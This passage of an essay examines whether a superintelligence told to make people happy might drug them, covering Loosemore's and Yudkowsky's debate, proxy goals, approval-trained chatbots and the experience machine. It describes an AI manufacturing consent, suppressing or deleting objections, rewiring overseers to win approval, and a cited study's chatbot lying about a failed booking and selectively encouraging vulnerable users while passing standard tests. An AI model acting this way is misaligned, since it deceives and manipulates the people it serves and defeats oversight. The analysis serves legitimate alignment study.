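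Loosemore supports this by arguing that any very intelligent system knows that many of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its conclusions, and that it has to cut its searches short. It therefore knows that its reasoning sometimes fails. When the programmers say that the drip plan results from a design error, they give it strong evidence of such a failure. To carry on with the plan, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks no coherent mind could follow that doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes.

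In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the longer version of his paper, he adds that a machine that ignored such evidence about the drip would probably have ignored similar evidence many times before. It is hard to see how a machine like that could have become superintelligent.

Loosemore attributes the stories to one kind of design, in which an AI reasons from explicit statements and maximises a score. He thinks human minds try to satisfy many weak constraints at once, and he would build an AI the same way, so that the context of a goal always affected how the AI pursued it. He also expects a rigidly logical AI to notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself this way.

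The most direct reply came from a commenter on the longer essay, who argued that if the programmers write a definition of benevolence and program the AI to maximise it, the AI has no reason to switch when it realises that they would have preferred another definition. Loosemore answered that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and that his paper examined the gap between ordinary usage and the code. Another commenter then accused him of mixing up the two senses, which Loosemore dismissed as incoherent and pedantic.

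### Whether the AI has made a mistake

The dispute depends on what the AI's goal is. If the goal is what people ordinarily mean by happiness, Loosemore is right. The drug plan fails by that standard, and the protests of nearly everyone on the planet are excellent evidence of this. An AI that dismissed them would be like a translator who insists on her own understanding of a word when every native speaker says she is wrong. We could reasonably doubt such an AI's judgement about other things.

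If an AI's goal is to raise the level of pleasure in people's brains, it can plan to drug them without misunderstanding anything. It can agree that its programmers meant something else and that everyone hates the plan. It can also accept that its reasoning may be wrong. If a doctor showed it that the drug would stop working after six months, it would look for a better drug, because the doctor's evidence affects how much pleasure it expects people to feel. From people's protests, it learns only that they will be upset until they get the drug. Loosemore's contradiction therefore doesn't arise, and this AI could be as coherent and dangerous as the cube agent.

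Loosemore has a stronger case on how programmers might build a safer machine. He suggests checking code, which would compare the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers would rewire them without first asking permission. He suspects Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction, and says designers could give efficiency a low priority.

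An AI whose goal is to have satisfied programmers could reach this plan without any special devotion to efficiency, because rewiring them achieves the goal. The plan breaks a rule only if the AI has a separate rule requiring permission before it does anything to anyone. Loosemore seems to have such a rule in mind, and programmers trying to build a benevolent machine might well include one. But Yudkowsky was describing a different design, an AI that tries to produce approval.

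### Goals that point to something still to be discovered

Programmers might also try to avoid a proxy by giving the AI a goal that it has to investigate, such as "improve human wellbeing". Unlike "maximise smiles", this goal doesn't specify what counts as success. People looked for gold long before anyone knew its atomic number, and they could be wrong about whether a yellow lump was gold. An AI could likewise aim to improve wellbeing while treating its own understanding of wellbeing as incomplete.

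Such an AI would treat smiles, ratings and brain scans as rough guides. If every measure improved while people begged it to stop, it would have reason to doubt the measures. It might learn from history and psychology that people often resent being controlled, even when the control makes them comfortable. Loosemore expects something close to this from an intelligent machine. It is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which allows this kind of goal as well as any other.

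Someone still has to give the AI the goal, and Bensinger's warning about imperfect criteria applies to that too. A language model would understand the words, but its training might give it some other goal.

The investigation could also end with an answer that most people would hate. If hedonism is true and the drug has no bad side effects, an AI that discovered the truth about wellbeing would favour the drug. If a desire theory is true, it would usually reject it. The AI might have to act before it was sure. Suppose the drug gives people lives worth 10 if hedonism is true and 1 if it is false, while ordinary improvements give them lives worth 7.5 either way. If the AI thinks hedonism is true with probability *h*, the drug's expected value is 10*h* + (1 − *h*), or 1 + 9*h*. This is greater than 7.5 when *h* is above about 72 per cent. An AI that was 80 per cent sure of hedonism would therefore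 drug everyone, even though it had honestly tried to find out what was good for them. (The calculation assumes that one scale can compare the two theories, which is doubtful.)

Protests might not change a superintelligence's mind. It would have predicted them, so it would learn little from hearing them. They also fit both theories quite well, since a hedonist can say that people fear the drug only because they have never tried it.

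The word "wellbeing" also may not refer to anything as definite as gold. If one person uses it for contentment and another uses it for achievement, research can't show that either is using the word wrongly. The AI would have to choose between the two meanings, and the standard it used to choose would in effect be its goal.

### Asking people first

A simpler safeguard is to subtract points when people object. Suppose people report their happiness on a scale from 0 to 10, and an AI scores each plan by the average minus 5 times the share of people who object. Ordinary improvements to people's lives would give an average of 7.5, and nobody would object. The drug would give an average of 10, and 95 per cent of people would object before taking it, but none would afterwards.

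| Plan | When the AI asks | Average happiness | Share objecting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvements | Before or after | 7.5 | 0% | 7.5 |
| Drug | Before | 10 | 95% | 5.25 |
| Drug | After | 10 | 0% | 10 |

If the AI asks people beforehand, the drug loses 4.75 points and scores lower than ordinary improvements, but if it asks afterwards, the drug loses nothing and scores much higher. A larger penalty wouldn't change the result when the AI asks afterwards, because nobody objects by then and the penalty is multiplied by zero. When the AI asks beforehand, any penalty above 2.5/0.95, or about 2.6, is enough to rule out the drug.

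*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a similar distinction for agents that can change their own goals. A "hedonistic" agent judges a future by the goals it would have then, so it may gain from giving itself goals that are easy to achieve. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present goals, while taking into account that those goals might change. The AI in the drug case changes other people's preferences instead of its own goals, but its designers face the same choice of whether to judge the result by the preferences people had before the change or the ones they have after it.

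Hibbard's 2004 design used the later standard. The AI would seek agreement from the people it currently recognised, including any it had already altered. To use the earlier standard, it would have to judge its plans by the values people held before it changed them. (How much their later approval should count morally is a separate question.)

### How an AI could manufacture consent

Asking people first protects them only if the AI cannot influence their answers. In the example, the drug scores 10 − 5 × 0.5 = 7.5 if half of the people object, which is the same as ordinary improvements. It scores higher if fewer object, so the AI does not have to convince everyone. If the AI reduces the share who object from 95 to 40 per cent before it asks, the drug scores 8.

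The AI could persuade people to take the drug in many ways. It could describe the drug as a treatment for sadness and tell true stories about people whose lives it had saved. It could ask lonely people in midwinter and bereaved people just after the funeral. It could become a trusted friend to millions of people, learn what each one most wanted to hear, and mention the drug only after several years. The *Reason* review quotes Bostrom as saying that "Human beings are not secure systems". He was discussing whether an AI could escape from confinement, but an AI that could talk its guards into releasing it could probably also talk many people into taking a drug.

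The AI could also proceed in small steps. Suppose it begins with a mild tonic that raises average happiness to 8.1, and only 10 per cent of people oppose it. The tonic scores 8.1 − 0.5 = 7.6, slightly more than ordinary improvements. People who take it become a little more contented and less likely to object to a stronger dose. After enough steps, everyone is on the drip. The AI has asked permission every time, but most of the people who agreed to the final dose would have refused it at the start.

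Programmers could block this route by counting only the objections that people would have made before the first dose. But by then the AI may have been talking to those people for years, and it could have influenced their objections. The programmers cannot forbid all influence, because good advice also changes people's minds. They would have to define the difference between informing people and manipulating them, and any measurable definition would be another proxy for the AI to exploit.

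The AI could also prevent people from expressing their objections, much as the falling beam kept the Outcome Pump's user from pressing his regret button. An AI that loses points for each recorded objection could delete the records, word the question so that few people understand it, or ask only people likely to agree.

A strict rule that the AI must have permission before it acts would be safer than a penalty, because no amount of predicted happiness could outweigh a refusal. But the AI would still score higher if people said yes, so it would have a reason to get them to agree by any means the rule allowed.

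## What happens when AI systems are trained to please people

Companies already train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. This is different from telling an AI to make humanity happy, but the ratings are also a proxy for how good an answer is, and people sometimes give high ratings to answers that only make them feel good.

### How approval training works

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to open a café. The chatbot writes two answers, one praising her courage and the other warning that her savings would cover only four months' rent. Human raters choose the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score answers by predicting which ones raters would choose. They then have the chatbot answer new questions, score the answers with the preference model, and adjust the chatbot so that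 high-scoring answers become more likely.

The scores work like the ratings of chess players. In the usual version, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, raters are expected to choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*). If 60 per cent of raters prefer the praise, it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points more than the other answer.

The adjustment can turn this mild preference into a strong tendency. Suppose the chatbot originally praised such plans 10 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each tenth of a point by which praise outscores the warning multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7. A lead of 0.41 points then multiplies them by about 58, so the chatbot now gives praise about 87 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of the raters preferred the warning.

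The score does not record why raters preferred an answer. Some may have chosen the praise because they thought the plan was good, and others because it cheered them up, but training reinforces the praise equally either way. Raters also choose within minutes, while the café might take a year to fail. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) that approval training works well when people can judge success at once, as with working computer code, but badly when they want help with relationships or hard decisions. A common result is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what pleases them even when it is untrue or against their interests.

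### From simulated users to ChatGPT

Companies can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of hiring raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this might lead to, using small models and other AI models that played the users. In one setting, the simulated users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

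In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. In one version, only 2 per cent of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest would reward good advice, so the chatbot could please everyone only by telling the two groups apart. The trained model encouraged the vulnerable 2 per cent and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in its behaviour.

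The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always defended the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, even when it planned to deceive them. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of a paternalistic motive. But it shows that an AI can talk about people's wellbeing while harming them.

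A milder example soon followed among real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI rewards its models for several things, such as correct and safe answers, and the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

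The checks before release failed for a related reason. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, so it relied on approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. In its first statement, which a user quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when users like the model.

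Later evidence suggests that ordinary preference models are less dangerous than raw ratings from users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, such as confirming a user's false belief or making a personal decision for them. They collected 32 answers to each prompt from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a standard preference model to choose the best. Choosing this way hardly changed the share of bad answers, whereas choosing by users' ratings might have raised it. Neither this study nor OpenAI's account reports a chatbot that had learned to single out gullible users, as the simulated one did.

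### How flattery affects judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

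The team then ran three experiments to test how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table compares participants who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
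|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, about 1 point on a seven-point scale for belief and half a point for willingness. But in their letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, against 50 per cent of those who had received flattering ones. A warm tone made no difference to these judgements. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

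Participants also preferred the replies that had this effect. They rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would therefore make it more flattering.

The experiments have no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. In the live chats, nobody checked who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation and did not follow their relationships afterwards.

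### Immediate satisfaction, later satisfaction and wellbeing

A user can like an answer when she reads it and later regret acting on it. She can also remain pleased with advice that has made her life worse. Her immediate satisfaction, later satisfaction and wellbeing can therefore all differ, and training on user approval usually measures only the first.

Sharma and colleagues used AI tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by how far each might give the user false beliefs or replace the user's own values and decisions. They found conversations with each risk, but severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of false beliefs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the risk was moderate or severe.

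Users gave ratings well below average when they had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it. Some said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret, so the low ratings are expected. But users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had ended relationships or moved house because of it, still gave above-average ratings. Asking users for ratings again later would catch only the mistakes they had noticed.

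Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They adjusted the internal activity of one model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and had them talk to the model every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

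Participants' attachment, however, grew. Each week they were sadder about the conversations ending, and this sadness increased faster with the warm versions, even though people also felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also find in addiction. After four weeks, the conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health.

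A developer who trained on ratings from first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. Training on those ratings would favor warmth only up to a point, because people liked the moderately warm versions best and the warmest put some of them off.

### Loneliness, dependence and chatbots that help

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied whether chatbots make people lonelier. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

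People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used it. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. At equal levels of use, for instance, the voice groups were less lonely than the text group by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and this advantage faded with heavy use.

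On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain either change.

Other studies are more encouraging. Fang and colleagues cite several in which chatbots reduced loneliness, sometimes after only a short period of use, and one in which a chatbot seems to have helped prevent suicides. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of better mood and greater happiness. Chatbots also don't always encourage people to rely on them alone. In the OpenAI and MIT study, the text version of ChatGPT reminded users of the value of human relationships in about 23 per cent of its messages.

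These benefits are compatible with the disappointing results from longer trials, because a conversation may comfort someone that night without changing her life a month later. Kirk and colleagues also recruited a cross-section of British adults, many of whom were probably not lonely and had little to gain from a companion. A chatbot might help only isolated people, and an average across everyone could hide that benefit.

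How people feel about a chatbot may depend more on repeated use than on how much information it has about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of the user, and others had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on this personal information. In an earlier pilot, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional than necessary, so the team had to rewrite its instructions.

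Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and others, which found that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice can make people less satisfied with their interactions with other people. If so, a chatbot could gain users' approval partly by making them less satisfied with their friends.

### From flattery to drugs

The aspiring café owner wants a business that will survive. Praise improves her mood and the chatbot's rating, but it doesn't make the café more likely to succeed. The pleasure drug likewise makes people feel better without giving them the other things they want. The studies show that people's approval can reward an AI for doing this even when it can only talk.

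These findings don't show an AI choosing to drug or rewire people to make them happy. The closest case is the simulated therapist that encouraged drug use, but its users already wanted the drugs, and it was rewarded for agreeing with them. Training an AI to win approval also doesn't necessarily make approval its final goal. A chatbot may flatter people out of habit, as a waiter may praise every dish a customer orders, without planning to make anyone happier.

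An AI would need to plan much further ahead to put a population on a drip. Williams and colleagues tried training their models over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful. The researchers expect that better training methods would make manipulation more effective. Companies have strong reasons to develop such methods, because they would also help AI do useful long tasks. It is uncertain how quickly the danger would grow.

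People could also still correct the chatbots. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because enough people could see something was wrong with the model, even though its trial users had liked it. A drug that left everyone content would be harder to withdraw, because people would be less likely to see anything wrong.

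## Whether happiness from a drug or a machine makes a life go well

Nobody has made a perfect pleasure drug. The closest thing is electrical stimulation of the brain, which researchers have let some animals and a few people control themselves. It is a form of direct intervention because it changes feelings without changing the circumstances a person cares about. These experiments raise doubt about whether "maximise pleasure" is a clear instruction.

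### Animals and people with a button

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of their brains. The discovery began when one of Olds's electrodes missed its target and ended up in the basal forebrain. The rat kept going back to the place where it had received the current. Olds then taught it to press a lever that switched the current on, and it pressed tirelessly.

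According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats seeking the same reward will leap over hurdles or endure electric shocks to their feet to reach the lever, and may press it for 24 hours or more until they drop from exhaustion. The article also repeats an unpublished story in which macaques would not let go of the device until a mechanic on the air-force base used a motor from an aircraft's landing gear to pull it away.

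The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in the 1950s. His best-known patient, B-19, was a young man with depression. Heath was also trying to make him heterosexual, which psychiatrists now regard as unethical. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed a button that stimulated his brain about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

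In another experiment, published in 1963, Heath's group gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button, and kept changing which of his electrodes each one operated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this as a clear example of mind control. In 1986, doctors described a woman who could stimulate her own brain at home. At times she did so all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene.

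### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach doubt that these people felt much pleasure, even though they seemed addicted to it. Berridge and Kringelbach (2011), in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, point out that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the current felt nice. It aroused him sexually without giving him an orgasm, and made him want more sex and more stimulation. The woman at home felt some erotic sensations too, but her doctors recorded extreme thirst and underlying anxiety.

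Berridge and Kringelbach explain these cases by distinguishing liking, the pleasure itself, from wanting, the motivation to get something. The two usually go together, as when someone craves a slice of cake and then enjoys it. But they depend on partly different brain systems, so an electric current can increase one without the other.

Researchers can measure liking in a rat by watching its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones, much as newborn babies do. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a 1991 experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein in which brain stimulation made rats eat at least four times as much as usual. The rats' faces showed no extra enjoyment of sweet food, and if anything, they reacted as though the sugar tasted bitter.

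Dopamine seems to work similarly. Rats that have lost about 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant systems still lick their lips at sugar, and people whose dopamine levels rise sharply do not report more pleasure. Some patients with Parkinson's disease on high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, typically without intense enjoyment. Marcus's dopamine drip, taken literally, might therefore leave people full of cravings.

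Stimulating a few tiny "hotspots" in the brain with other chemicals, such as opioids, does increase liking, at least in rats. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that this can double or triple the rats' signs of enjoying a sweet taste. The hotspots have to act together, and suppressing one can cancel the effect of stimulating another. Berridge suggests that this fragility may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

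An AI told to maximise pleasure could easily increase the wrong thing. Suppose it tests two brain implants. People press implant A's button 500 times an hour but rate their pleasure at 3 out of 10. They press implant B's button 10 times an hour and rate their pleasure at 8. An AI that judges pleasure by how often people press the button will choose A, and one that judges it by their ratings will choose B.

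People's reports of their feelings are not a perfect measure either. Berridge argues that people can misdescribe what they feel, and that a liking reaction can occur in the brain without any conscious feeling. In one experiment he cites, cocaine addicts worked for doses too small to give them any feeling of pleasure. A hedonist would presumably care only about pleasure that someone feels, so an AI that served hedonism would have to find out which brain activity produces that feeling.

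Berridge and Kringelbach's reading of the old cases is uncertain, because the records are sparse and the fact that B-19 did not exclaim is weak evidence that he felt nothing pleasant. They accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure, and that others relieve pain or depression. But in one modern study they describe, patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region long associated with pleasure, usually could not tell whether the current was on. One man simply mentioned that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and would like to, and he went the next day.

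### Whether the effect would last

An AI that could reliably produce liking would still have to sustain it. *Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay that defends changing the brain to make people permanently happy, describes two ways the brain makes this difficult. Each dose of a pleasant drug has less effect than the one before, and stopping brings on the opposite feeling. For instance, someone who relies on a calming drug may end up with constant low-level anxiety.

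Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that repeated drug use may weaken the brain's pleasure response to the drug while strengthening the craving for it. An AI that raised the dose whenever people asked for more might be responding only to the craving.

People also tend to return to their usual mood after their circumstances change. In a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little more than an eye, 72 per cent of those who answered said they were moderately happy. Their average rating was +3 on a scale from −5 to +5 that compared their present state with the best and worst periods of their earlier lives. If people also return to their usual mood after unusual joy, better circumstances will raise their mood only for a while, which gives an AI that counts pleasure more reason to intervene directly.

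*Wireheading Done Right* claims that electrodes avoid this problem because their effect doesn't fade. But animals that keep pressing a lever for the current show only that they still want it. In Heath's patients, who had severe mental illnesses, relief was short-lived and symptoms returned when the current stopped.

A lasting improvement in mood is biologically possible, because some people are cheerful for most of their lives without treatment. A superintelligence might discover how their brains sustain this mood and reproduce it in others. The objection that pleasure drugs wear off would then no longer apply.

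### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick set such practical problems aside in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She could choose years of experiences in advance, and while inside, she would believe it was all really happening. Others could plug in too, so she would not need to stay outside to look after them.

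Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the machine, and gave three possible reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind, whatever she believes about herself. And the machine would confine them to a world that humans had made, cutting them off from any deeper reality.

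Nozick thought that people have a reason to refuse a machine that offers them more pleasant experience. They would have no such reason if pleasant experience were all that mattered, so something else must matter too. The argument applies to hedonism and to any other theory that makes wellbeing depend only on what happens in a person's mind, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls mental statism.

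The pleasure drug offers less than Nozick's machine because it provides enjoyment without the illusion of writing a novel or making a friend. Anyone who refuses the machine because its friendships are unreal has the same reason to refuse the drug. But someone might accept the machine and still find the drug too monotonous.

Nozick then imagined machines that would remove some of his own objections. A transformation machine would make the user whatever kind of person she wanted to be, such as someone with the courage to build a hospital in a war zone. A result machine would bring about anything she wanted to achieve in the real world, such as a hospital in a poor country. Nozick still found these machines disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them.

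### A pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky had a similar argument with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery by simulating it. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls telling Stock that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much better that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky said he would then make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

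Stock assumes that people do science for the enjoyment, so a better source of enjoyment would give them everything they wanted from it. Yudkowsky answers that an effect of an action need not be the only reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing an essay, he is glad to lose the pain, but he may also want to finish the essay. To show that people value only happiness, one would have to show that it is the only result they care about for its own sake, not just that it is among the results of everything they do.

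A commenter on the essay doubts that the pill could work. He compares it to a phantom limb, which the brain may produce when its signals do not match. Someone who felt the joy of a great discovery would search her memory for the discovery and find nothing. The makers of the pill could add a false memory, but then the pill would no longer simply enhance her mood; it would deceive her about her own life, as Nozick's machine does.

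Another commenter defends Stock's side by arguing that when one person values science for its own sake and another doesn't, the obvious explanation is that science makes the first person happy. But that might explain only how she came to value science, and it doesn't follow that happiness is what she values. Parents may love their children partly because of hormones, but few would trade their children for the hormones.

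### How many people would refuse

Philosophers long assumed that nearly everyone would refuse Nozick's machine. Felipe De Brigard suspected that people who refused were mainly attached to the life they already had, so he reversed the choice in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a stranger comes to the door, tells the householder that his whole life has been a computer program, and asks if he wants to be unplugged.

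De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already living in an experience machine and to choose whether to leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to leave. The figure was 13 per cent among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that refusing to enter Nozick's machine is no evidence that people value contact with reality.

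In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Dan Weijers argued that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay the same, best explains why people refuse the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he tried to remove as many biases as he could from the thought experiment. Participants chose between the machine and reality for a stranger who had spent half his life in each without noticing the difference. Nearly all his best experiences had come from the machine. Participants had to ignore the effects on other people and assume that the machine always worked. About 55 per cent chose the machine. Weijers concluded that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

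Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2017) compared Nozick's experience machine with a pill that gave people pleasant experiences and another that improved their abilities. Kelly Inglis (2021) used an example closer to the pleasure drug, a machine that would give everyone pure pleasure without any simulated world. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 77 per cent of the professional philosophers who answered Nozick's original question said they would not enter his machine.

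| Choice | Asked by | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | PhilPapers survey | 13% |
| Enter Nozick's machine | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| Take a pill for pleasant experiences | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| Take a pill for better abilities | Hindriks and Douven | 89% |
| Stay in the machine, real life unknown | De Brigard | 46% |
| Stay in the machine, real life in prison | De Brigard | 87% |
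| Stay in the machine, real life rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Choose the machine for a stranger | Weijers | 55% |
| Connect everyone to a pure pleasure machine | Inglis | 5% |

### How much the status quo explains

Attachment to the status quo explains some of the refusals. If people cared about reality above all else, nearly all of De Brigard's participants should have left the machine, whatever their lives outside were like, but many chose to stay even when leaving meant being rich in Monaco.

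But it probably doesn't explain all of them. In Hindriks and Douven's study, 71 per cent declined to enter the machine. If people only wanted to stay where they were, about the same share of De Brigard's participants should have declined to leave it. Yet only 46 per cent chose to stay when they knew nothing about their real lives. The others seem to have had some reason to choose reality, although it may have been curiosity or the hope of a better life.

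These comparisons are rough because the studies used different participants and different stories. De Brigard's groups were also small. If they were equal in size, each had 24 people, and the difference between 54 and 50 per cent amounts to one person. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's scenarios treat relationships differently from Nozick's. Someone leaving the machine knows that she is losing everyone she has ever loved, while someone entering it soon forgets that she has lost anyone. Smith's own experiments suggest that this difference makes status quo bias look stronger than it is.

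The two pills are more informative, because both would change a person's present life, so dislike of change cannot easily explain why far more people would take the pill that improved their abilities than the one that gave them pleasant experiences. Most people apparently welcome a change that helps them do things, but are more divided about one that only makes them feel as if they had done them.

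The philosophers' answers are harder to interpret. Some defenders of Nozick's argument think experts judge thought experiments more reliably than students do, because experts are used to accepting strange assumptions. But philosophers learn early in their training that the machine is supposed to refute hedonism, so many of them may be repeating a familiar answer.

### The hedonist's defence

Even if everyone refused the machine, hedonists could deny that this refutes them, because people's choices show what they want, and hedonism is a theory about what is good for them. A father might refuse because he wants to look after his real children, giving up some of his own wellbeing for theirs, as parents often do. Nozick let other people plug in too, so that no one would need to stay behind for them, but it is hard to stop caring about them just because he stipulates that they will be fine.

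People may also fail to accept the other assumptions. Anyone whose computer has crashed may find it hard to believe in a machine that never breaks down. In ordinary life, pleasant illusions also often end badly. A man who ignores signs that his business partner is stealing from him may be happier for a year and then ruined. Someone who has learned to distrust such comfort may recoil from the machine even though Nozick stipulates that she will never discover the illusion.

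In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard cites as further evidence users of Second Life, an online world, who find meaning and fulfilment there. But the friends they make in Second Life are real people, whereas a friendship in Nozick's tank would be an illusion.

These replies weaken the argument from the machine, but they don't show that hedonism is true. Few of Inglis's participants thought that a future of pure pleasure for everyone would be a good one, which is also awkward for hedonists. Hedonists can reply, as they do to protests against the drug, that people can't judge what they have never tried. But they could say this however many people objected, so it does little to support their theory.

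Pearce, who hopes for a superintelligence that feels everyone's pain, has a plan that avoids some of these objections. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argues that humans should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He would change people's genes so that their moods stay within a much higher range but still rise and fall with events, rather than keeping everyone in constant bliss.

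For example, a failed experiment might now lower a chemist's mood from 2 to −3, and after the change it might lower it from 12 to 7. She would still prefer success and have a reason to find out what went wrong. She would also still be doing real chemistry, so most of Nozick's objections to the machine would not apply to her.

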